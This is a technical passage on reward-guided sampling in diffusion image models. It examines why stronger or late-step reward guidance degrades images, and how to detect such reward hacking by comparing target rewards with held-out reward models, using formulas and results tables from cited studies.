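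Increasing the guidance scale λ makes the drift worse because the guidance, including its error, grows relative to the base score, which holds the sample near the data. The error comes from evaluating the reward at the clean-image estimate, and it grows in proportion to λ. That growth alone does not explain the collapse, because the guidance also grows in proportion to λ and the error remains the same fraction of it.

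Their own method, LiDAR, behaved very differently. All its scores improved as λ rose, and they settled on λ = 5,000. LiDAR scores the rough images from its preliminary run, usually 50 of them, and then steers each noisy sample $x_t$ with

$$\sum_i \big(w_i^r - w_i\big)\,\frac{\hat x_0^{\,i}}{\sigma_t^2},$$

where $\hat x_0^{\,i}$ is the $i$-th rough image and $\sigma_t$ is the noise level. The weights $w_i$ depend on how close each rough image is to the sample, and $w_i^r$ also includes the factor $e^{\lambda r}$. Both sets of weights sum to one.

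This contrast seems to favour the explanations that attribute the drift to the gradient or the clean-image estimate, since LiDAR uses neither. However, raising λ has little effect once the best rough image has nearly all the weight in $w^r$, so guidance at λ = 5,000 is not 5,000 times as strong as at λ = 1. The rough images also limit what the method can steer towards. Universal Guidance has no such limit, and that alone could explain the difference between the two curves.

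Some methods also multiply the whole guidance term by a separate factor. Takakura and colleagues kept λ at 30 for ImageReward and multiplied a four-sample plug-in estimate by factors from 2 to 12. The reward improved somewhat but did not surpass that of steepest guidance. They suggest the multiplier may amplify the bias in the estimate as well as its useful part. Reducing the scale does not remove the bias either, since Dandapanthula and Boffi find that no smaller constant λ reproduces the exact tilt in their Gaussian model.

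More guidance isn't always harmful. *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026) tested reward guidance with 10, 20, 30 and 40 sampling steps, and every metric improved over the baseline at every step count. The targeted rewards generally rose with guidance strength. However, its analysis of how the reward builds up during sampling covered only strengths from 0.10 to 0.20, which may be below the point where damage begins. Dhariwal and Nichol's noise-trained classifier also kept raising precision up to a scale of 10. The scale at which the decline begins evidently depends on the reward model and the sampler.

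### The scale of classifier-free guidance

Papers also use "guidance scale" for the strength of classifier-free guidance, which often runs alongside reward guidance. Kim and colleagues set this scale to 7.5 in the experiments above. Classifier-free guidance doesn't use a reward model, and raising λ doesn't change its scale.

Too much classifier-free guidance can also spoil an image. *ProxT2I* (2025) varied the guidance scale over 256 prompts, using a model not yet trained on a reward, and found that quality peaked at a scale of around 4. *Guidance Matters* (2026) reports that HPSv2 strongly favours large classifier-free scales, even when the guidance is strong enough to degrade the images. To find out why, it varied the saturation of real photographs and the guidance scale of generated images, and concluded that human-preference models favour saturated pictures.

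Oversaturated colours are therefore not evidence of an adversarial reward gradient when the classifier-free scale is high. HPSv2 is also an unreliable metric for comparing values of λ, since it may score images higher for the saturation that strong guidance adds. If HPS has the same bias, the drop in HPS in Kim and colleagues' experiments must reflect some other kind of damage.

Reward scores can rise and then fall as guidance gets stronger even when the guidance doesn't use reward gradients. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) varied the guidance weight for versions of SDXL fine-tuned on human preferences. Reward scores improved up to a weight of about 6 and then declined. As the weight rose, the images became less natural and eventually chaotic.

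The two kinds of guidance can also overlap. *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model* (2025) trains a network to choose the classifier-free weights and can include a reward in the training objective. It warns that optimizing the reward directly may lead to reward hacking, so it combines the reward with a loss that keeps guided samples consistent with the data. A fair sweep over λ should hold the classifier-free scale fixed, preferably running once at a low scale and once at a high one.

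### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about what happens as λ rises with everything else fixed.

| Cause | Target reward | Other signs | What should delay the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile reward gradients | Keeps rising | Unrelated reward models do not follow; formula rewards escape | A robust or smoothed reward |
| Departure from the training distribution | Keeps rising while the true reward turns down | Decline speeds up as samples leave familiar data | A reward model and denoiser trained on wider data |
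| The sampler's approximations | Can stall or dip | Variety shrinks quickly within each mode | Damping, or more samples per estimate |
| Exact tilting by a flawed reward | Keeps rising | Drift persists with a perfect sampler | A better reward |

The dip in the third row is the overshoot from the Gaussian model, so it occurs only when the reward has a peak. The second row is based on Li and colleagues' theory of how the error grows with the target reward. For a neural reward on real images, nobody has derived a curve precise enough to identify a cause from the curve's shape alone.

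In Kim and colleagues' results, the target score rose while the held-out scores fell. The explanations in the table all predict this pattern, though the third does so less clearly. The learned schedules also had a turning point, and their loss was a formula, not a learned reward model, which counts against fragile reward gradients as a complete explanation.

Experiments that change one part of the system would be more informative than another sweep. If the decline started at a higher λ with a robust copy of the reward model, fragile gradients would be a likely cause. If it started at a higher λ with damping and the original reward model, the sampler's approximations would be a likely cause. Damping also weakens the guidance, so runs with and without it would have to be compared at equal target reward rather than equal λ. Doubling the number of steps and halving the push at each one would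 test the effect of oversized steps.

The direction of the drift would also help distinguish plug-in bias from adversarial gradients. An experimenter could generate each image with and without guidance from the same noise, and measure how far guidance moved it. Finishing a noisy image many times without guidance would show the directions in which the base model's images vary. Plug-in bias should mostly move samples along the directions of greatest variation, whereas adversarial gradients should move them further than expected along directions in which the base model's images hardly vary. Human ratings at each λ would show whether the score or the picture deteriorates first. Automatic scores cannot settle this because they may share the reward model's errors.

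## Whether the last denoising steps are to blame

The effect of guidance depends on both its strength and its timing. Early denoising steps determine what is in the picture and where, and late steps add texture and fine detail. If the drift consists of fine patterns that raise the reward model's score, the late steps are the most likely cause, and the simplest fix is to turn guidance off before the end. But if the drift comes from guiding too strongly on inaccurate early estimates of the image, this fix removes guidance from the wrong steps.

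### Coarse structure first, texture last

Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, explain the order with a short calculation. In their flow model, the noisy image is $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\varepsilon$, so $t$ is the share of noise and falls from 1 to 0 during sampling. Any image is also a sum of wave patterns, each with a spatial frequency $k$, the number of times it repeats across the picture. Natural images have most of their power at low frequencies, and it falls off roughly as $|k|^{-\alpha}$. Gaussian noise has the same power at every frequency. The signal-to-noise ratio at frequency $k$ is therefore, up to a constant,

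$$\mathrm{SNR}_t(k) = \Big(\frac{1-t}{t}\Big)^2\frac{1}{|k|^{\alpha}}.$$

In a greyscale image 512 pixels across, with $\alpha = 2$ and the same overall variance as the noise, a pattern that repeats once across the image rises above the noise at about $t = 0.99$. A pattern that repeats 10 times rises above it at about 0.89, and one that repeats 100 times at about 0.45. The finest stripes the pixels can show, with 256 repeats, stay below the noise until about 0.24. Most text-to-image models work on a compressed representation instead of pixels, so these numbers do not apply to them exactly, but coarse structure should still emerge before fine detail.

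Savani and colleagues also measured when the reward changes. For 256 prompts, they estimated the finished image at every step, scored it with PickScore and recorded the change from the previous step. The changes were largest early on and shrank towards the end, which they take as a sign that decisions about composition account for most of the improvement. But the measure counts falls as well as rises, and early scores don't reliably predict the final one. In one pair of runs, the estimated reward dipped at $t = 0.86$ in the first and at $t = 0.71$ in the second, yet both finished at about 0.90. Still, if ordinary sampling has little reward left to gain in the late steps, a sampler that keeps pushing for reward there can mostly change only texture.

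### What a late push can change

The second argument for blaming late steps is that few denoising steps remain to remove whatever the gradient adds. The earlier two-direction example shows how much this matters, with a standard deviation of 1 along the manifold (visible content) and 0.01 across it (a faint pixel pattern).

Suppose the sampler pushes a sample when the remaining noise has variance $v$. If the denoiser is perfect and the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, the fraction of the push that survives to the finished image is

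$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + v},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the images in that direction. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, half of a push along the manifold survives, but only about one part in 10,000 of a push across it. By the time the noise has fallen to 0.01, half of a push across the manifold survives too.

If the reward gradient passes through the denoiser, the denoiser's derivative multiplies it by the same fraction before the sampler applies it, so early pushes across the manifold shrink twice. For a linear reward and sampling that starts from noise with a standard deviation of 10, the final shift builds up as follows.

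| Standard deviation of remaining noise | Visible content, gradient through denoiser | Pixel pattern, gradient through denoiser | Pixel pattern, raw gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 49.5% | 0.01% | 33% |
| 1 to 0.1 | 49.5% | 1% | 33% |
| 0.1 to 0 | 1% | 99% | 33% |

When the gradient passes through the denoiser, the case for blaming the late steps is about as strong as it could be. Stopping guidance when the noise reaches 0.1 would remove 99% of the pixel pattern but only 1% of the visible change.

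With a sampler that skips the denoiser's derivative, each of the three stretches contributes a third of the pattern, so stopping early would leave two thirds of it in place. The early pushes are much larger in this sampler because the guidance term scales with the amount of noise a step removes, and their size makes up for the small fraction that survives. The last steps' share of the pattern therefore depends on the sampler, even in a case simple enough to solve exactly. A real denoiser also filters less cleanly than a perfect one, so some of the pattern could get through earlier than the table suggests.

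In the face-restoration tests, the gradient mostly added wrinkles and skin texture, which fits this account. However, the tests varied the strength of the guidance, not its timing.

### The interval test

Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared early and late steps directly in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*. They fine-tuned three versions of FLUX.1-dev to raise PickScore, one using only the first and noisiest 25% of noise levels, one using only the last 25%, and one using all of them. For each of 200 prompts, annotators checked the three resulting images for signs of reward hacking, such as oversaturation, oversmoothing or a lack of detail, and marked the worst as hacked.

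The version trained on late levels had a markedly higher hacking rate. The version trained on early levels had the lowest rate, while the version trained on all levels still had a considerable one, which the researchers attribute to the late levels it included. These human judgements are evidence that late steps are to blame. But the annotators picked the worst of three, so the rate measures how often a version was judged worst, not how often its images were hacked. If the late version were always slightly worse than two other badly hacked ones, its rate would be 100%.

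The signs of hacking also do not match the theory well. An adversarial pixel pattern adds fine detail, whereas these annotators looked for missing detail and excess colour. Shen, Li and colleagues suggest that the late version overfitted to PickScore's bias towards smooth images. They describe similar biases in other reward models, towards reddish tones in HPSv2 and towards overexposed areas in ImageReward. These are errors in which images the models score too highly, and following a smooth, steady gradient would lead to them as surely as following a fragile one.

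The test also gave early steps an advantage that they lack in guidance. Guidance has to estimate the finished image from a noisy one, and early estimates are poor. Direct-Align, the training method in this test, avoids most of that estimation. It starts from a finished image, adds known noise, and later subtracts most of it, so the network predicts only the small remainder. The recovered image shows the coarse structure even in the noisiest 5% of the process and is nearly indistinguishable from the original at 25%. A guided sampler cannot do this because it has no finished image to start from.

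The same researchers ran a larger study with HPSv2.1 as the reward. Trained annotators rated images for 500 prompts, and the table gives the share they rated excellent for realism.

| Model | Steps trained | Excellent realism |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | none | 8.2% |
| ReFL | late | 5.5% |
| DRaFT-LV | late | 8.3% |
| Direct-Align | all, with less weight on late ones | 5.9% |
| SRPO | Direct-Align with a changed reward | 38.9% |

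Direct-Align did slightly better than ReFL but worse than DRaFT-LV, both of which train only on late steps. If late steps were the main cause of hacking, it should have beaten both. The researchers also attribute Direct-Align's loss of realism to reward hacking. SRPO made far more difference by changing the reward. It scores each image against two versions of the prompt, one with a desired word such as "realistic" and one with an unwanted word, and optimizes the difference, so that a bias common to both scores cancels out. The comparison favours SRPO because the desired words asked for realism, but it still suggests that the choice of reward can matter more than the choice of steps.

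*Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* reports a comparison that supports the same conclusion. Three methods fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev to nearly the same HPSv3 score, between 11.83 and 12.06. The paper measured image quality with MUSIQ, a network that rates a picture without seeing the prompt. The MUSIQ score fell from 72.9 to 56.8 with ReFL, which trains on late steps, and to 59.4 with AlignProp, whose gradient also reaches earlier steps. It rose to 75.9 with Flow-GRPO, which trains on the whole process without a reward gradient. Quality loss was more closely associated with using the reward gradient than with which steps were trained. However, AlignProp only partly tests the early steps, because its gradient weakens as it propagates back to them.

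Another reason late steps have a bad reputation in fine-tuning is that earlier gradient methods trained mostly on them. They did so because backpropagating through a long chain of steps is computationally demanding and unstable. Shen, Li and colleagues note that training with DRaFT becomes unstable beyond five steps. As a result, much of the hacking that researchers have seen came from models trained mostly on late steps, which leaves open whether training on early steps would have done better.

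*Explore or Converge?* (2026) offers a competing explanation for the problem in fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. It attributes the problem to giving every step the same reward, computed once from the finished image, which lets the model find shortcuts that raise the total reward without improving the image. This explanation does not easily apply to guidance, because a guided sampler computes a new gradient from a new clean-image estimate at each step.

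### The case against early steps

Early clean-image estimates are blurry, and most reward models were not trained to score blurry images correctly. When choosing steps for BoNG, their gradient-free method, Kim and colleagues looked for when the estimate's reward begins to predict the finished image's reward. They wanted a correlation of about 0.6, and with Stable Diffusion 1.5 they began guidance at step 40 of 100. Even a correlation of 0.6 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the final reward.

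An early push can contribute to the drift if it moves the sample much too far in a direction that actually increases the reward. An unreliable early reward does not produce the drift by itself, because a mostly uninformative gradient leaves the final score low, as it did with the sports balls.

In the Gaussian example with a quadratic reward, the one-sample push does exactly that, since it is $1+2\lambda v_t$ times the exact one, where $v_t$ is the variance of the finished values still possible at step $t$. The damping schedule that Dandapanthula and Boffi propose divides the constant scale by this factor:

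$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda}{1+2\lambda v_t}, \qquad v_t = \frac{v\,t^2}{t^2+(1-t)^2\,v},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the base model's images and $t$ is again the share of noise. For $\lambda = 5$ and $v = 1$, the schedule gives these values.

| Point in sampling | Remaining variance | Corrected scale | Uncorrected push, relative to exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.45 | 11 times |
| Halfway | 0.5 | 0.83 | 6 times |
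| 90% of the way | 0.012 | 4.5 | 1.1 times |

A constant guidance scale of 5 is 11 times too large at the start of sampling and nearly right by 90% of the way through. If this bias causes the drift, switching guidance off at the end would remove it from the only steps where the scale was close to correct.

The schedule is exact only for a quadratic reward and a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. For other models, Dandapanthula and Boffi treat $\sqrt v$ as a setting to tune. With a linear reward on a Gaussian, the one-sample version has no bias, so damping would needlessly weaken early guidance.

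The FLUX.1 examples give the early-step account some support. Damping leaves guidance almost at full strength in the last steps, yet it kept the welder in the picture at the same nominal scale at which undamped guidance had removed him. If late guidance had removed him, damping should have changed little. Late guidance is also an unlikely cause because images form from coarse to fine, and a step that can alter only texture can hardly delete a person. The result is modest, with four images per condition, but unlike most of the other evidence, it links a specific failure to a specific part of sampling.

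The two cases therefore concern different faults, which could both occur in one image. Early guidance can plausibly change what the picture contains, as with a missing subject or a blue tint, and late guidance can plausibly add texture that people find meaningless or ugly. Saturation and overexposure are harder to attribute to either stage. They affect the whole picture, so they should come from the early steps, but fine-tuning on late steps made them worse.

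### Which rewards the noise protects

One argument for blaming the late steps applies only to reward models trained on noisy images. Training a classifier this way tends to smooth its gradients, but the limit on how steep it can be loosens as the noise fades. Its gradients may therefore be most fragile at the end of sampling.

An ordinary reward model, applied to the clean-image estimate, lacks the protection of training on noisy images. The network is equally rough at every step, but the denoiser lets more fine patterns through to it as the noise disappears. Late steps are therefore a risk for both kinds of reward, but for different reasons, and the remedies differ. Training on noisy images helps least in the last steps, where the noise is almost gone, while averaging the reward over randomly altered copies of the image can help at every step.

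Training rewards on noisy inputs also weakens the case against early guidance. The latent reward registers are small add-ons to a frozen diffusion model, trained to predict human preference from its noisy intermediate states. At a noise share of 0.8, they agreed with human choices in 68.3% of pairs, averaged over four benchmarks. On clean images from the same benchmarks, ImageReward agreed in 65.3% of pairs and HPSv3 in 74.8%. A reward this accurate on noisy inputs can be used for guidance before the clean-image estimate is sharp.

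### The windows that practitioners use

Many samplers apply guidance only within a window of noise levels, and the windows differ a good deal. For example, Jeon and Kim describe FreeDoM as repeating its guided step within a certain range. Goyal, Singh and Jamali-Rad (2025), in *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models*, ran both FreeDoM and Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion with guidance only between noise ratios of 0.7 and 0.3, or steps 70 to 30 of a 100-step sampler that counts down to zero.

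| Method | Reward | When it guides |
|---|---|---|
| FreeDoM and Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion, as Goyal and colleagues ran them | Aesthetic Score or PickScore | Noise ratio 0.7 to 0.3 |
| UniCoDe | Aesthetic Score | Noise ratio 0.6 to the end |
| UniCoDe | PickScore | Throughout |
| Latent reward registers | Preference, trained on noisy states | Strongest early, weaker in the middle, off at the end |
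| BoNG, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ImageReward, without its gradient | Four steps from noise level 0.6 |
| Reward damping | Any differentiable reward | Weak early, nearly full strength late |

Goyal and colleagues' own method, UniCoDe, combines reward gradients with repeated selection among several candidates. They start aesthetic guidance late to preserve the structure of the image. With PickScore, they guide from the beginning because a complex prompt may require a different structure. On this view, the right guidance window depends on what the user wants to change as well as on the risk of reward hacking.

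*Latent Reward Registers* says that corrections at low noise bring little benefit and "can distort fine details". Its sampler raised HPSv3 on SD3-Medium, a text-to-image model, from 8.55 to 10.70, while MUSIQ rose from 73.2 to 75.0. A reward gradient can evidently raise its target without an obvious loss of quality when it acts mostly in the early steps. But the method also ties the size of each correction to the size of the ordinary denoising step, and the paper does not compare its schedule with one that continues corrections to the last step.

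Video guidance follows a similar pattern. Nguyen-Truong, Vu and Huynh (2026), in *Off-Manifold Refinement*, steer a video generator with a second network that predicts how a scene should continue, so that objects move more plausibly. They guide only in a middle band, because the early estimate is mostly noise and the late structure is already fixed. The share of videos that both followed the prompt and looked physically plausible rose from 47% to 52% over 400 prompts. They chose the band with a coarse search on separate data and report no scores for the alternatives. (By "off-manifold" they mean a deliberate move away from the generator's own path, which they regard as an improvement.)

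Goyal and colleagues' results incidentally let us compare windows. The reward is the Aesthetic Score, and all values below are relative to unguided Stable Diffusion 1.5, which scores 1.

| Method | Guided noise range | Reward | Match to prompt (CLIP) | Distance from base images (CMMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion | 0.7 to 0.3 | 1.15 | 0.990 | 2.33 |
| FreeDoM | 0.7 to 0.3 | 1.27 | 0.983 | 3.14 |
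| UniCoDe | 0.6 to the end | 1.61 | 1.003 | 3.12 |

UniCoDe kept guiding to the end, gained the most reward and was the only one of the three methods that did not lower the match to the prompt. FreeDoM stopped guiding at 0.3, yet it moved just as far from the base images and gained less than half as much reward. So late gradients do not always ruin the samples, and leaving them out is not enough to keep a sampler close to the base model. The comparison can't show more than that, because UniCoDe also selects among candidates and takes 500 steps, while the other methods take 100. CLIP may also miss damage to fine texture, which is the kind that late steps should cause.

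### The same guidance at four different times

Kim and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled test. They moved BoNG's four guided steps to different points in a 100-step run while holding the scale, the reward and the number of particles fixed. The scores are for the best of four images, chosen by ImageReward.

| Guided steps | ImageReward (target) | CLIP score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
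| none | 0.713 | 0.284 | 0.532 |
| from step 20 | 0.753 | 0.282 | 0.523 |
| from step 40 | 0.875 | 0.286 | 0.559 |
| from step 60 | 0.849 | 0.287 | 0.526 |
| from step 80 | 0.866 | 0.287 | 0.528 |

Guidance from step 80 raised the target almost as much as guidance from step 40, but GenEval accuracy did not improve. Kim and colleagues explain that the composition is settled by then, so late guidance can refine an image but not correct what it shows. Raising the target without improving GenEval accuracy looks like mild reward hacking. But the CLIP score also rose slightly, so these images may have been better in ways that an object detector does not measure.

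The differences in GenEval are also small. The gain from step 40 was 2.7 percentage points, and the largest loss was less than one point. These results come from a single random seed, and with one chosen image for each of 553 prompts, chance alone can easily shift an accuracy near 0.53 by two points.

BoNG only pulls particles towards another image that the model is already making, so it has no direct way to add an adversarial pattern to the texture. The test shows when guidance can still change the composition, but not whether late gradients cause the drift. A fixed scale also does not keep the total amount of guidance constant, because the distance between particles and the effect of each step both change during sampling.

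The missing experiment would apply the same total guidance in an early, middle or late window, or evenly over all steps, while keeping the reward gradient, base model, prompts and seeds fixed. For a sampler that adds fresh noise, total guidance could be measured as the sum of $\|\delta\|^2/(2\sigma_t^2)$, where $\delta$ is the guidance push at each step and $\sigma_t$ is the scale of the random noise, as in the proposed comparison of guidance with selection. Because $\sigma_t$ usually shrinks towards the end, a late push adds more to this sum than an early push of the same size, so the experimenter should also compare the windows at equal target reward.

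People would then judge content and texture separately. If late steps are to blame, guidance in the late window should raise the target and worsen the texture while leaving the content unchanged. If the early excess is to blame, guidance in the early window should remove subjects or flatten colours, and damping should restore them. Repeating every run without the denoiser's derivative would test the two-direction example, which predicts that fine patterns will then also appear after early and middle guidance.

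## Detecting the drift with rewards that were not optimized

Human ratings are slow to collect, so most papers look for drift with a held-out reward, a reward model not used for guidance. If the target reward rises because the pictures have improved, a held-out model that measures something similar should also score them higher. If guidance has instead exploited errors in the target model, the held-out score should stay flat or fall, unless both models make the same errors.

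### How the check works

The experimenter fixes a set of prompts and a random seed for each image, so every guided image has an unguided counterpart generated from the same noise. The sampler generates the set at several guidance scales, from zero to a scale that visibly degrades the images, with the number of steps and the classifier-free scale unchanged. The target and held-out reward models both score every image. The two scores have different units, so the experimenter divides each change by the standard deviation of that score among unguided images for the same prompt. A plot of the held-out change against the target change shows where the two diverge.

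Even when nothing goes wrong, the held-out score should rise more slowly than the target. An identity from Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, predicts how much it changes under exact tilting:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}[r'] - \mathbb{E}_p[r'] = \mathrm{Cov}_p(r', w), \qquad w(x) = \frac{e^{\lambda r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{\lambda r}]},$$

where $r$ is the target reward, $r'$ the held-out reward, $p$ the base distribution and $\tilde p$ the tilted one. If the two scores follow a joint bell curve with correlation $\rho$, the held-out score rises by $\rho$ standard deviations for each standard deviation that the target gains. With $\rho = 0.4$, a target gain of 3 standard deviations should bring a held-out gain of 1.2.

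The right-hand side of the identity involves only the base model's images, so experimenters can compute a reference value before guiding anything. They score a large batch of unguided images with both reward models, then average the held-out scores, weighting each image by $e^{\lambda r}$. If the held-out scores of guided images average well below this value, the sampler is probably doing more than reweighting the base model's ordinary output.

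The line becomes unreliable at high λ, when a few images carry almost all the weight. If the reward is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, $N$ weighted images are equivalent to about $N e^{-\lambda^2\sigma^2}$ equally weighted ones, a number called the effective sample size. For a batch of 10,000 images, it is about 180 when tilting raises the target by 2 standard deviations and about one when tilting raises it by 3. In an ImageNet experiment, Sargood and colleagues limited their main comparison to the seven of 19 class–prompt pairs whose effective sample size exceeded 1,000.

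### Three rewards that take turns

Tang and colleagues optimized the noise of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for each of three rewards in turn (the Aesthetic Score, HPSv2 and PickScore) and used the other two as tests. They ran each optimization with and without their penalty on improbable noise, and averaged every curve over 1,000 random seeds.

The optimized and unoptimized rewards diverged most clearly when the Aesthetic Score was the target, and HPSv2 and PickScore fell unless the optimizer used the penalty. That these two scores didn't fall with the penalty is only weak evidence of real improvement, though. The penalized runs eventually raised the Aesthetic Score from 5.37 to 8.59, and a real gain in appeal that large should have raised the other two scores as well.

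HPSv2 and PickScore depend on the prompt, so these test scores could have fallen either because the pictures became unnatural or because attractive pictures no longer showed the prompt's subject. A score that ignores the prompt would better detect unnatural images, and one that depends on the prompt would better detect lost subjects.

Rotating the target also makes it possible to compare what happens when two rewards swap roles. Correlation is symmetric, so under the bell-curve assumption exact tilting predicts the same slope whichever reward is the target. If HPSv2 falls when the Aesthetic Score is the target but the Aesthetic Score rises when HPSv2 is the target, their ordinary correlation cannot explain the difference. It is more likely that one of them is easier to exploit.

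Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar rotation for a guided sampler in *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment*, using ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore as the steering rewards. They reasoned that reward hacking would lower the scores on related metrics. That holds only if the related metrics do not share the weakness that guidance exploits.

### Fifty pairs of ImageNet classes

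*When Inference-Time Reward Steering Hacks the Reward*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, applies more varied checks to the same kind of sampler. The base model is conditioned on one ImageNet class, while the reward scores the image against a prompt for another. For example, the model might be given the label "panda" while HPSv2 scores how well the image matches a prompt for a lion. The 50 pairs tested range from similar classes to very different ones, as measured by the distance between their CLIP text embeddings.

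When the two classes were close, guidance could produce the animal in the prompt. In the panda-to-lion case, a held-out classifier gave "lion" a probability of 0.81. Beyond a certain text distance, the steering reward stayed high but the other measures no longer supported it.

| Measure | Distant pairs | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 (target) | 0.34 | Nearly the same when label and prompt match |
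| Probability of the prompted class, two held-out classifiers | About 0.14 | 0.81 for panda to lion, one classifier |
| ImageReward | −0.71 | +0.30 when label and prompt match |
| Position in DINOv2's feature space | Far from both classes | |

The pattern was the same with PickScore as the steering reward.

Like the white duck, the successful lion had left the base model's distribution for its label while remaining a recognizable animal.

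The classifiers and ImageReward cannot show on their own that the distant cases were unnatural, because an ordinary photograph of a panda would also score badly when the prompt asks for a lion. A fairer baseline for ImageReward would be unguided images scored against the same mismatched prompt. The DINOv2 result is the most informative about drift. The samples were far from both classes in the feature space of DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions, so they were not simply unchanged pandas, though they could still have been natural pictures of something else. The average probability of 0.14 is also ambiguous, since every image might have looked slightly like the prompted class, or one in seven might have been a good picture of it.

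The paper also reports adding a classifier-based class-validity term to the steering reward. This preserved the class better but achieved somewhat less reward, which the paper describes as a tradeoff, not a fix. It presents its results as a case study of one generative setup. All four of its checks come from an ecosystem of CLIP-style pretraining, a limitation the paper acknowledges, and it treats them as proxies for the truth.

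### Shared pretraining

This warning applies to most held-out checks in the literature. HPSv2 and PickScore are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, and the Aesthetic Score uses CLIP features. ImageReward builds on BLIP, another network trained on images and captions.

A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose two rewards are weighted sums of the same features $\phi(x)$, with $r = a\cdot\phi$ and $r' = b\cdot\phi$. A small step of size $\eta$ along the gradient of $r$ changes the held-out reward by

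$$\Delta r' = \eta\; b^\top J J^\top a,$$

where $J$ is the derivative of the features with respect to the pixels. If $JJ^\top$ is the identity matrix, and $a$ and $b$ have length 1 and a cosine of 0.6 between them, each unit of target reward brings 0.6 units of held-out reward. The result is the same whether the features changed because the picture improved or because of an invisible pattern, since both rewards see the image only through $\phi$. A rise in $r'$ therefore cannot separate the two cases.

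Real reward models don't share features this completely, because fine-tuning changes them. However, adversarial patterns often transfer between separate networks, especially those with similar architectures and training data. *Spectral Evolution Search* uses cross-reward evaluation to show that its method resists hacking, but it also says that reward models in general are hypersensitive to fragile high-frequency features. If that is right, a pattern made to raise one model's score may well raise the scores of others.

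Tang and colleagues' results show that transfer is incomplete, since HPSv2 and PickScore fell although both belong to the CLIP family. A score closely related to the optimized reward would normally rise clearly with it, so a fall in that score is stronger evidence of trouble than a fall in a distant one, and a rise is only weak evidence of success.

Some papers test with a network closely related to the guiding network. For style transfer, *Temporal Alignment Guidance* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2025) guided sampling with one of OpenAI's CLIP models and evaluated the results with another, to avoid inflated scores. The two models differ mainly in the size of the patches they divide an image into. Such a test catches patterns that depend on one network's exact weights, but may miss those that rely on what both networks learned.

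### Shared tastes

Reward models can also agree because their training data contained the same preferences. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper that preference models penalize images that are deliberately dark, blurred or sad, even when the prompt asks for them. They edited the same face to show different emotions and tested whether each model scored the image with the requested negative emotion above a happy one. The table shows the share of correct choices.

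| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, without preference training | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| ImageReward | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| HPSv2 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| HPSv3 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

BLIP did much better than ImageReward, which builds on it, so the bias towards happy faces probably comes more from the preference data than from the pretraining. A held-out reward with an unrelated architecture could therefore share the bias. If the target and held-out models both give cheerful pictures higher scores, both scores will rise as guidance replaces an angry face with a smiling one.

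Preference models can also raise false alarms because their scores reflect taste. Guo, Qian and colleagues show real photographs with painterly blur or ghostly figures that preference models score far below zero. These are natural images, so a low preference score does not show that a picture has left the data manifold.

A disagreement between two scorers does not prove adversarial drift either. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) tuned the sampling settings of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX for HPSv3, and also measured how often Gemini preferred the results. For most settings, the win rate rose when judged by HPSv3 and fell when judged by Gemini. In one example, the prompt asked for a black-and-white image, and HPSv3 scored a colour picture above a black-and-white one. The tuned sampler learned to neglect such details in favour of general attractiveness. The two scorers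 disagree here as they would under adversarial drift, but the cause is that the sampler ignored part of the prompt.

### Which scores rise together

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tracked many scores while optimizing a few. They fine-tuned Janus-Pro, which generates images token by token rather than by diffusion, so their results bear only indirectly on guidance. But their findings about the scorers are relevant to any audit that uses the same ones.

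They trained with HPSv2, with the object detector Grounding DINO, with both together, and with ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps, and the scores in the HPSv2 run began to collapse shortly after step 1,200.

| Training reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | HPSv2, Aesthetic Score | Correct composition, match to the prompt's meaning |
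| Grounding DINO or ORM | The reward used in training | HPSv2, Aesthetic Score, DeQA (image quality) |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | Both, moderately and more steadily | Biases of each reward remained |

PickScore, VQAScore (which measures agreement with the prompt) and UnifiedReward (which combines quality and agreement) did not rise consistently under any training reward. The supplement to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* reports similar trends for Janus-Pro with seven billion parameters instead of one billion. In the larger model, training with Grounding DINO also raised ORM, which the paper attributes to their shared emphasis on recognizable objects.

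These groupings depend on more than whether the networks are related. Grounding DINO and ORM are very different networks, but their scores rose together because they measure similar things. PickScore and HPSv2 are both CLIP models trained on human preferences, yet PickScore did not reliably rise with HPSv2. A held-out reward should therefore be chosen for measuring a different aspect of the picture from the target, not only for its architecture. Its correlation with the target on unguided images indicates its independence better than its name does.

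Every training reward also led to structural artifacts, such as duplicated limbs, distorted tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether the rewards could detect these artifacts, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each pair sharing a prompt, with artifacts in only one of the two images. For each pair, they gave a reward one point if it scored the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

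| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
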